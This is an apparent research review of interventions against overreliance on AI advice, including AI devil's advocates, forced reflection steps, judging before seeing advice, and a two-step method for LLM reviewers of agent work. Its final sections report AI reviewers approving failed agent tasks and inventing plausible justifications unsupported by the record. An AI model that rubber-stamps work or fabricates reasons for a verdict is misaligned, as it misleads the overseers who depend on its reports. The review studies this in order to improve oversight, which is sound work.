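Juniors enjoyed the discussion more when the AI only gave counterarguments. One said the AI's dissent made them feel less like the only person who stood out. When the AI relayed juniors' ideas, they watched the group ignore those ideas. A senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

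That remark bears on the authenticity objection. The relayed messages contained a colleague's real opinion but carried less weight because they seemed to come from a machine. The relay protected the junior by hiding who held the view, yet authentic dissent is effective because a person visibly holds it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, an earlier manuscript of the same study, adds that seniors noticed the AI changing its position as the group's opinion shifted, and some came to see it as contrary. Any program that always opposes the current consensus will eventually look this way.

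Only 12 juniors used the relay, and their groups were made up of anonymous strangers. Seniors might take the messages more seriously if they knew a colleague could have written them, although the junior would then be easier to identify.

The study measured how people felt about the discussion and how much they wrote. It could not measure errors, because neither decision had a correct answer. There is also little sign that the AI changed what the groups decided, since about 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preference.

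*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report by the same team, compared discussions with and without AI counterarguments in 12 groups. Participants were more satisfied when the AI was present, but their sense of safety did not change significantly. The report probably describes the same groups as the 2026 study, because the juniors' safety ratings with the AI have the same average and spread as those from the 2026 study's 12 counterargument groups. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

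### Advocates as part of a facilitator

The biggest improvement in decisions came from a system that played devil's advocate as one of several tasks. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three were asked to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Everyone saw the same four facts about each candidate, and each member also had two facts that the others lacked. The members' information pointed to different candidates, so they could work out the answer only by pooling what they knew.

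An AI facilitator built on GPT-5 followed the chat in two thirds of the groups. After each message, it scored three possible contributions from 0 to 100 for likely helpfulness: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, and arguing for an alternative. Quick agreement without objections raised the score for arguing. If the best score was above 70, the facilitator posted that contribution, either to the whole group or privately to one member. This rule is more selective than objecting after every eight messages, and it aims dissent at moments when a group may be settling too early.

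Without the facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (33%) agreed unanimously on the right candidate. With it, 26 of 46 did (57%), and the figure was the same for the public and private versions. The facilitator had no access to the facts about the candidates, so it could not have steered groups towards the answer. In the public version, groups also shared more of the private facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7.

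This experiment did measure whether decisions were correct, but the AI made no recommendation for anyone to accept or reject. Its results therefore apply to groups that fail to share information, which is a different problem from overreliance. The experiment also tested the three kinds of contribution together, and most participants received both a summary and a challenge, so the summaries might account for the whole gain.

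Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the improvement may come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one. The share of groups that united behind a *wrong* candidate matters just as much for assessing agreement bias.

### A hostile critic for designers

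The critics described so far joined group discussions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) tested one in a study of 45 design students working alone. Each student drafted a new version of a city website where residents report problems such as potholes, then revised the draft. Before revising, one third of the students reflected on their work without further guidance. Another third followed written prompts about how different groups might object. The rest received eight objections from an AI agent, in two batches, each presented as coming from someone the design would affect.

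This comparison is more informative than most because the written prompts show how much of the effect requires a model. Students given the agent and students given the prompts both said they had reconsidered what makes a design effective, with each group averaging 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for those who only reflected. They also edited more of their ideas, averaging 1.9 with the agent and 1.6 with the prompts, compared with 0.5 for those who only reflected. The difference between the agent and the prompts could be chance. When asked how much the activity had changed their thinking, only the students given the agent scored significantly higher than those who only reflected.

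People said the agent made them reconsider, and their edits support this. Some edits were sensible responses to specific objections. One student had planned for software to merge duplicate reports automatically. After the agent objected that residents might feel their effort had been wasted, the student changed the plan to keep each person's name on the merged report. But the researchers only counted edits and had no one judge whether the designs had improved, so the study doesn't show whether the agent helped people catch errors.

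A devil's advocate agent loses much of its value as a safeguard when the author decides what it may examine. Students could mark parts of their design as closed to further criticism, and 11 of the 15 did so to protect ideas they already had. Some exempted their plans to use a chatbot or AI, although an outside critic might have most to say about those parts of a public website.

Several students also felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent. Han and Martelaro warn that people may treat this testing as validation, even though nobody had asked actual residents. Psychologists have the same worry about human devil's advocates.

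### Would a better model solve the problem?

The only AI devil's advocate tested directly against wrong AI advice ran on GPT-3.5, and current models argue far more skilfully. There is also slight evidence that arguments can help people when an AI system is wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people answered questions with an LLM's help. In the rare cases where the LLM was mistaken, participants who saw arguments were more accurate than those who did not. The analysis was exploratory, and an advantage found in so few cases may not hold up.

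A more skilled devil's advocate could also do more harm. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and its users accept every answer. An advocate then opposes every answer and persuades the users to switch 30% of the time, whether or not the adviser was right. The users correct six of the 20 errors but abandon 24 of the 80 correct answers, so their accuracy falls from 80% to 62%. To keep accuracy at 80%, the advocate would have to change users' minds about wrong answers at four times the rate it does about right ones. The required ratio rises with the adviser's accuracy.

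It is unclear whether people can tell good objections from bad ones that well. Many students in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not, and an AI adviser talked them out of correct answers. A persuasive devil's advocate could likewise turn users against a system they were right to trust.

A fair test would repeat Chiang's experiment with a current model and many more wrong recommendations, and report separately how often groups rejected the adviser when it was wrong and when it was right. So far, the evidence supports using an AI devil's advocate to make people discuss and revise their work, but not relying on one to stop them from accepting wrong advice.

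## Does requiring people to question the AI's work reduce overreliance?

A cognitive forcing function is a step in an interface that makes users think about the task before they can go on, whereas they can ignore the objections of an AI devil's advocate. The step might be a compulsory question, a delay, or a button they have to press to see the AI's answer. In a 2021 experiment, steps like these reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Later results are mixed, and in the main experiment on compulsory questions, even the better question was not significantly more effective than no question.

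### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often make diagnostic errors because they are biased or put the facts together badly, even though they know enough to get the answer right. A hospital can teach doctors about these errors and hope they remember the lesson. It can also build a step into the diagnosis itself, such as a checklist, a "time-out" before the doctor decides, or a requirement to rule out an alternative. A doctor who has settled on flu, for example, might have to name another illness that fits the symptoms and explain why the patient doesn't have it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which built-in steps improved diagnoses more than teaching did.

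Buçinca and colleagues brought the method to AI advice because explanations had failed to stop people from accepting wrong suggestions. They argue that people form a general impression of how good the system is and then follow it, rather than studying each explanation for poor reasoning as designers had assumed. They base this on dual-process theory, which holds that people make most judgements by quick rules of thumb and reason slowly only when something prompts them. The compulsory step is meant to prompt this slower reasoning.

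### A forced pause before the advice

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people online and kept 199. For each picture of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates to remove, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options.

A simulated AI named the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the questions. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates. Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in one version with a note when the AI was unsure. Three versions used a forcing function:

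- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion and explanation appeared after 30 seconds.

None of these versions asked participants to question the AI, although later papers sometimes imply that they did. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that the experiment required users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) describes participants as having the explanation without the recommendation, but the interfaces held back both. The experiment is therefore evidence about delaying or withholding advice, and it supports compulsory questions only by analogy.

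Each participant used two versions and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three of every 12.

| Share of answers | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Choosing what to remove* | | | |
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| *Both choices together* | | | |
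| Right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 30% | 26% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance on the choice of what to remove from 64% to 48%, a difference too large to be likely due to chance. Overreliance on both choices together fell from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance. People with a forcing function were still far worse at spotting the right ingredient on these questions than people who had no AI to mislead them.

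The forcing functions made no significant difference to accuracy across all the questions. They improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, so they may have reduced it when the AI was right. A rough estimate from the averages is that, when the AI was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if its advice appeared immediately and about 67% of the time if they had a forcing function. The gap could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the extra step making people reject some good advice as well as some bad.

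Even a small loss of this kind matters when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 questions, and the same rates apply. A forcing function would gain about two right answers on the ten questions where the AI was wrong and lose four or five on the other 90. It could still be worth using where missing the AI's errors would do enough harm.

### Who benefited, and who disliked it

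This experiment provides weaker evidence than the usual summary suggests for its often-cited finding that users dislike the designs that protect them best. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show which protected people best. Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than advice shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but not as significantly less trustworthy or less pleasant to use.

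The claim rests mainly on correlations. When the AI was wrong, people did better with systems they liked and trusted less. A forcing function might cause both the dislike and the better answers. But participants who noticed the AI's mistakes would also have had good reason to trust it less, which would produce the same correlation.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants at the median score for need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing functions mainly helped the high-scoring half. In that half, the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. In the other half, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

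A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the two groups differ, and they look more alike on the simpler choice of what to remove. When the AI was wrong, accuracy on that choice rose from 8% to 29% among people with high scores and from 9% to 26% among the rest, both significant increases. The dislike, however, did come from the high scorers. With a forcing function, their trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and they liked the system less, while the other half's ratings hardly changed.

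Later attempts to use forcing functions have not consistently reproduced the benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced. They did particularly badly among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the pattern that Buçinca and colleagues suspected. If an organisation makes such a step compulsory for everyone, the people least inclined to check may therefore benefit least from it.

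### Asking about the AI's plan

Office workers often have to review several pages of text, which takes longer than judging a picture of a meal. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) raised the question of whether forcing functions would work when people use AI to write. Ghosh and colleagues tested this by requiring people to answer questions about the plan an AI system proposes before it produces a draft.

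In a session of about an hour, 214 people recruited online, mostly in Britain, reviewed AI work on five writing tasks: a short library notice as a warm-up, an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay, council minutes that needed restructuring, and a news summary. For each task, they saw a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had written both in advance, so everyone reviewed the same material.

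The researchers planted one error in each of three plans and carried it into the draft. The plan for the product reviews contained a wrong step, the plan for the minutes lacked a necessary one, and the plan for the news summary included irrelevant ones. The other two plans were sound. Participants first rated how ready the work was to use. They then went through one of four procedures:

- **Assumptions (45 people):** they picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or by writing their own answer. They had to do this for at least one step.
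- **What if (50 people):** they chose the most critical step and considered how the result would change if that step failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people):** they answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **Neither (60 people):** they clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI, with a possible bonus for good comments. The researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted error, and used it to measure overreliance on the three flawed plans and underreliance on the two sound ones.

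The plan for the product reviews shows the effect the researchers hoped for. In separate interviews, one participant skimmed the draft and didn't know how to start checking it. The assumptions question prompted them to return to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source material.

### Did naming assumptions work?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that naming assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance. People who named assumptions had the lowest overreliance of the four groups, and people who answered the what-if question had the highest. The difference between those two groups was significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons) and, judging by the reported effect size, was at most about 20 percentage points.

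No other difference in overreliance was significant. Naming assumptions did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with clicking a button to proceed, which is the comparison that matters to an organisation deciding whether to add a question. Asking both questions did not significantly reduce it compared with asking either one or neither. The result is therefore stronger evidence about which question to ask than about whether to ask one.

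Even the significant difference is less certain than its p-value suggests. The effect size implies that the researchers treated three answers from each of 95 people as 285 independent answers. But someone who misses one error may well be more likely to miss the next, so the data contain less information than the test assumes.

A second analysis, in the paper's appendix, was meant to deal with this problem. It allowed for repeated answers from the same person and for differences between tasks and participants, but its results seem to contradict the main finding:

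| | Assumptions | Both | Neither | What if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | 33% | 42% | 52% | 58% |

Taken literally, these figures mean that people who named assumptions were the worst at judging the work. The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded the answers backwards, so that the figures are error rates. The order of the groups would then match the unadjusted results. The same mistake would also explain why tasks with planted errors came out easier in this analysis, although participants had been less accurate on them. But Ghosh and colleagues report no such mistake, and describe the two analyses as consistent. Even if the figures were reversed, it would still be unclear whether naming assumptions helped, because the appendix gives two tests comparing it with asking nothing. One is significant (p = 0.002), and the other, which corrects for multiple comparisons,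 is not (p = 0.33).

The experiment found no sign that the questions made people reject sound work. Underreliance was highest among people who were asked nothing and lowest among those who named assumptions, though none of the differences were significant. Only two of the five plans were sound, and one of those was for the 45-word library notice, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in false objections.

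The questions at least took little extra effort. Participants rated the workload of each task on a five-point scale covering mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Average workload did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.39). Participants also rated how mentally demanding the questions themselves were. They rated naming assumptions the least demanding, significantly less than answering both questions but not significantly less than answering the what-if question.

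Ghosh and colleagues also report that users thought the what-if question more helpful even though it worked less well. The users' ratings don't establish this, since the difference between the two single questions was not significant. Users did rate the combination significantly higher. In the interviews, where 12 people tried each question separately, six preferred naming assumptions, four preferred the what-if question and one preferred no question. Users' opinions still didn't match their performance, because the combination they found most helpful didn't make them significantly better at catching errors.

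### Provocations and reported critical thinking

Other researchers have AI write both the work and the challenges to it. These challenges, which they call provocations, are critiques, questions or alternatives shown alongside a suggestion. For example, a person choosing job candidates might see the AI's proposed criteria with a note on what those criteria leave out.

*It makes you think* (2025) tested provocations with 24 people drawing up shortlists. The researchers found signs of many kinds of critical thinking in participants' accounts of the experience. Participants' reactions depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, and whether they could act on the provocation. The paper leaves measuring the effect to future work, so it doesn't show whether participants accepted fewer mistakes.

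von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, reflect on two tools that had users contribute their own thoughts before giving more help. ArtBot might ask whether knowing that an artist worked during a revolution changes the user's reading of a painting. Privy asks developers about the privacy risks of an AI product they are planning. The researchers tested ArtBot with 13 people and the AI version of Privy with 12.

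Many users paused to consider their own views, and some were mildly frustrated. Experts sometimes found the questions condescending or redundant. Beginners sometimes treated the tools as experts, which could lead them to give the tools' suggestions too much weight. A tool meant to reduce reliance on AI may therefore become another AI that people rely on. Von Davier and colleagues think questions drawn from the subject work better than a generic "why?", but they did not compare the two.

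Studies like these show that people notice a provocation and often feel that it made them think. As with the ratings of AI devil's advocates, that feeling doesn't show whether they caught errors. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who answered compulsory questions did not report significantly more critical thinking than people who only clicked a button. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) warn against substituting satisfaction or confidence for measures of reliance. They cite an experiment in which people enjoyed searching with an LLM more even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

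Blanchard and colleagues distinguish whether a question makes users suspect an error, whether it makes them check for one, and whether it changes their decision to act on the answer. A general prompt to be careful may only make users suspect an error. In one study they review, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect on whether medical students took its diagnostic advice. In contrast, descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task.

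Checking also has to be easy enough. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. It also cites an experiment in which showing people part of the AI's solution, leaving them to fill in the gaps as a forcing function might, made them less likely to accept wrong answers than giving no explanation. Showing the whole solution, which gave them everything they needed to check, worked better still.

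*Explainable AI is Dead* adds that forcing functions like those Buçinca and colleagues used still explain only the machine's own recommendation. They may push a person to think of other options but don't help the person assess them. A question about a named assumption has an advantage here because it gives the reviewer something specific to look up in the source material.

### Do people learn to answer without thinking?

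The main objection to a compulsory question is that users will get used to it. A reviewer who sees the same question 30 times a day may learn which answer is quickest and give it every time. This is likely under the theory behind forcing functions, because if people rely on a general impression of the AI instead of reading its explanations carefully, they could just as easily answer the question by routine.

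Some designs are easier to get through without much thought than others. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, neither question had a right or wrong answer, and participants could answer the assumptions question by choosing from a list, so anyone in a hurry could get past it with a few clicks. ArtBot and Privy asked for written contributions, and vague ones often led to less useful help. That gives people some reason to answer properly, but it also takes more time and causes more annoyance.

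Ghosh and colleagues looked for signs that participants were clicking through the questions without thinking. In their logs, people who had to examine one assumption examined more than one on average. When people in the what-if group chose the most critical step, they tended to choose steps that mattered to the task. Both patterns suggest that participants took the questions seriously, but they were doing only five tasks and hoped for a bonus. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so it would be hard to separate the effects of declining attention from those of a harder task.

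The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues took about 15 minutes, with 12 scored questions for each design. Neither experiment can show what happens after weeks of use. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of a research workshop, lists the effects of prolonged AI use on critical thinking as an open question.

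An organisation could test for habituation in its own work by planting known errors in a few AI drafts each week. It would compare catch rates and false-objection rates in the first week with those two months later, for staff who have to answer a question and for staff who don't. If staff who answer the question gradually lose their advantage while answering takes just as long, the question is using their time without improving their checking.

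Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, taking into account how unsure the AI is and how the user tends to think. They proposed this to make forcing functions more acceptable, but people might also take longer to get used to a question they seldom see. However, a system can be confidently wrong, and if it prompts users to think more only when it is unsure, those errors will reach them without a question.

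## Does it help to form a judgement before seeing the answer?

People usually reach a compulsory question after seeing the AI's work, which may already have shaped their opinion. An organisation can instead have reviewers commit to a view before they see the answer. In the main experiment comparing the two orders, experts who judged first followed an AI system less often, whether it was right or wrong. AI reviewers seem to gain more from a similar rule. They catch many more failures when they describe what success would look like before they see the work.

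### How a first answer pulls on later ones

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information people receive. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described it in 1974, showing that even an irrelevant starting point biases people's judgements towards it (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, *Stuck on Suggestions*, 2026). Advice from an AI system is usually relevant, so it is harder to say how much influence is too much.

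Researchers often measure this influence with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 50%. The weight given to the advice is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Moving about halfway is generally sensible if the advice is honest and independent of the person's own estimate. Research that Rosbach and colleagues cite found that people move only about 30% of the way on average, although family doctors who assessed cancer risk with an AI system moved 54%.

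In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 trained pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. The AI made them more accurate overall, and its estimate influenced their final answers nearly as much as their own earlier one did. But wrong AI advice overturned a correct earlier assessment at a rate of about 7%. The experts relied on the AI more when they worked against a timer.

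### What wrong suggestions do to radiologists

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories. Each scan came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of scans when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions were meant to establish its credibility. The study therefore resembles the experiments in which an assistant gives only correct answers before it fails. It also compares right suggestions with wrong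 ones, so it can't show how the radiologists would have done if they had recorded their own rating first.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include readings without AI. Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. For the most experienced readers, the share was the same both times, but each group supplied only 30 readings.

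A suggestion may also change where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers also looked at those cases less. If an all-clear from the AI makes people search less carefully, they have good reason to finish searching before they see it.

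### Advice first or judgement first

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested the order directly with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 dog X-rays and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before revealing the AI's assessment, and could then revise their answers.

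| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Right, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| *Findings on which radiologists seldom disagree* | | |
| Right, when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The first row understates the difference because most of the 33 findings were absent from any given X-ray, so everyone agreed about them. The AI's red flags allow a better test. A flag appeared whenever the AI was at least 60% confident, so findings just above and just below that threshold should look similar to a radiologist. Radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged first reported 25% and 40%. The larger jump in the first group suggests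 that the flag influenced those radiologists.

Taken at face value, the last two rows show that judging first gained four correct answers in every 100 cases where the AI was wrong and lost two in every 100 where it was right, though both differences are small enough to be chance. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. A hospital might still accept that trade if the AI's errors were especially dangerous, but the AI's flags had the least influence on the findings where errors would be most dangerous. When the AI flagged something that needed immediate care, the two groups reported it at nearly the same rate, 67% and 65%.

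The radiologists who judged first also made little use of the AI's answer once they saw it. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about one in 20 of those that differed from the AI's. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so the radiologists who judged first probably rejected many useful corrections. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and that reopening a finished analysis takes effort. Judging first seems to have made these radiologists anchor on their own answers instead of the AI's.

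The extra step took less time than the researchers expected. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray, although individual times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a real difference. The group that judged first found the AI less useful.

Evidence from other experiments is similarly modest. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which recording a prediction first slightly improved accuracy and another in which the order made no detectable difference. The decide-first version that Buçinca and colleagues tested did not differ notably from their other forcing functions.

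There is more recent evidence on who sticks to a first answer than on whether it is better to answer before or after seeing the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 answers from 27 people whose first answer differed from the AI's. Each additional point of confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This held after accounting for whether the person and the AI were right, so people were also less likely to correct mistakes they were confident in. The analysis was exploratory, and people chose their own confidence ratings, so something else about those answers could explain the link. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites several studies in which people discounted advice that was far from their first judgement, but also one in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's answer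 despite strong initial disagreement.

Many experiments ask people for a judgement, give them more information and then ask again. *First Impressions* (2026), which examines where online shops place AI summaries, takes this design from earlier work on AI advice. The design shows how much people change their judgements after seeing advice. An experiment also needs a group that sees the advice before judging, as Fogliato's did, to show whether judging first protects people.

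It is also unclear whether the benefit would last. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the system. People may learn to rush the step, as with compulsory questions. Fogliato's form began with every finding marked absent, so a hurried radiologist could have gone straight to the AI's assessment.

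### When the AI agrees with a mistake

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can reveal a disagreement, but it won't expose an error if the person and the AI make the same mistake. Worse, the person may take the AI's agreement as proof, which researchers call false confirmation.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examined confirmation bias in the same pathology experiment. When the AI's estimate was close to an expert's earlier, mistaken one, the expert's final answer tended to be closer to the AI's. Experts also generally became more confident when the AI agreed with them. To the researchers' surprise, time pressure weakened the link between agreement and following the AI, even though it increased reliance on the AI overall.

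Some of that link could arise without any influence from the AI. An expert who misreads an image may well misread it the same way two weeks later. If the AI makes the same mistake, the expert's second estimate will be close to the AI's even if the expert ignores the AI. The rise in confidence is therefore more worrying than the closeness of the estimates, because a confident expert is less likely to seek another opinion.

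Rosbach and colleagues also describe a study by Rosenbacke in which doctors judged the risk of recurring ear infections. Hardly any doctor revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all the errors in the study. Judging first couldn't prevent these errors and may have made the doctors more confident, but it didn't necessarily cause them, since a doctor who saw the AI's wrong answer at the start might have accepted it too.

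Standard measures of reliance leave out mistakes that the person and the AI share from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the usual four outcomes, all of which begin with the two disagreeing. When they already agree, researchers can't tell whether the person relied on the AI, so they exclude the case. A workplace that reviews only disagreements would miss the same mistakes. It could find some of them by having someone check a random sample of the cases in which the person and the AI agreed.

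### AI reviewers that approve too much

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, tested the order of steps as a safeguard for models that check other models' work. The work came from AI agents that carry out tasks by clicking, typing and moving between pages. Each reviewing model saw the task and a record of the agent's actions and screenshots, and judged whether the agent had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. The researchers counted partial success as failure.

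The records covered about 1,300 tasks. Most came from VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites for shopping, classified advertisements and forum posts, where the agent completed 47% of its tasks. The rest came from OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop software, where a different agent completed 22%. Scripts written for each benchmark determined whether the agent had succeeded. Andrade and colleagues corrected errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, and the corrected scripts matched human judgements 98% of the time on a separate set of records.

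The reviewers approved far too much flawed work. In the main comparison, they caught between 34% and 78% of failures, and several caught only about half. That comparison contains 14 set-ups from four developers, although Andrade and colleagues describe the models in their research as coming from more than 13 families. The reviewers often gave plausible reasons for these mistaken approvals. In one case, the agent named a location that appeared nowhere in its record, and the reviewer invented a justification for it.

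The usual ways of improving a model's judgement made little difference. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 47% of failures when it reasoned step by step. A majority vote over eight attempts raised this to 48%, and detailed instructions for this kind of task raised it to 53%. Voting can remove random errors, but it can't help much when most of the attempts are biased in the same direction.

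### Writing down what success looks like

Andrade and colleagues' remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the review into two steps. An ordinary reviewer produces its verdict *r* in one step, which the paper expresses roughly as:

r = h( ∏ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, q, τ, C) )

Here *q* is the task, *τ* is the full record of the agent's work, and *C* is the reviewer's instructions. The reviewer writes its response one piece of text at a time, and *yᵢ* is the *i*th piece. *P* is the probability of that piece given everything before it, including the task and the record. The product (∏) of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, and *h* converts the response into a verdict. Because each probability depends on *τ*, the record influences every word the reviewer writes.

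In the first step of the new method, the model sees the task but only a small part of the record, *τ₀*. In these experiments, *τ₀* was the opening screenshot. The model describes how someone would normally complete such a task:

k = g( ∏ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, q, τ₀, C) )

The function *g* selects one response, and *k* is the resulting description. In the second step, the model sees the full record and judges it with the description to hand:

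r = h( ∏ P(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, q, τ, C, k) )

Because the model wrote *k* before it saw what the agent had done, it couldn't adjust the standard to fit the work.

Most of the benefit comes from this separation. When Andrade and colleagues asked for the description and the verdict in a single response, with the whole record in view, the catch rate on VisualWebArena rose only from 47% to 49%. When they split the same instructions into two steps, it rose to 67%, and a specially written prompt for the first step raised it to 71%. In the single response, the model tended to write a description that matched what the agent had already done, much as people may anchor on an answer they have seen.

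In a shopping task that shows the difference, an agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant in a particular category with the word "killer" on its packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer", added the first result to the cart and stopped without comparing prices or checking out.

The ordinary reviewer called this a success and said the product was the cheapest, with no evidence for either claim. A reviewer with detailed instructions for web tasks also approved it. The two-step reviewer first wrote that a shopper would open the category, search for the word, sort the results by price, check the packaging, add the right product to the cart and pay. It then looked at the agent's work and noticed that the agent had neither sorted by price nor confirmed the word on the packaging, so it judged the task a partial success. Its explanation did not mention the missing payment, though its own description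 had included that step, which shows that a reviewer can have a good standard and still not apply all of it.

### Gains and false objections

The two-step method raised the catch rate in all 14 set-ups, by 8 to 25 percentage points. Overall accuracy rose by up to 14 points. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model, had the largest gain on both measures.

| Reviewer | Catch rate, one step | Catch rate, two steps | False objections, one step | False objections, two steps |
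|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-5, with extended reasoning | 78% | 87% | 14% | 15% |

False objections became more common in 13 of the 14 set-ups, by one to six points, though some of these objections may have been reasonable. In one task, an agent bought the first canvas print it found, and the benchmark's script counted the purchase as a success. The two-step reviewer rejected it because the agent had not checked whether the print was the cheapest, and a customer might well agree with the reviewer.

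Whether the extra catches justify the extra false objections again depends on how often the work is flawed. In the VisualWebArena test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method raised the share of failures caught from 47% to 71% and the share of successes wrongly challenged from 10% to 16%. With 53 failures in every 100 tasks, it would catch about 13 more failures and challenge about three more successes. If a better agent failed only five times in 100, the method would, at the same rates, catch about one more failure and challenge about six more successes.

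These models are all at least a year old, and the strongest had the least room to improve. Newer reviewers may catch more failures to begin with, but they will also have to judge newer agents. Andrade and colleagues found that reviewers were more prone to excessive approval when the agent was stronger than they were. Gemini 2.0 caught 28% of failures by an agent built on Gemini 2.5, and the two-step method raised that to only 42%.

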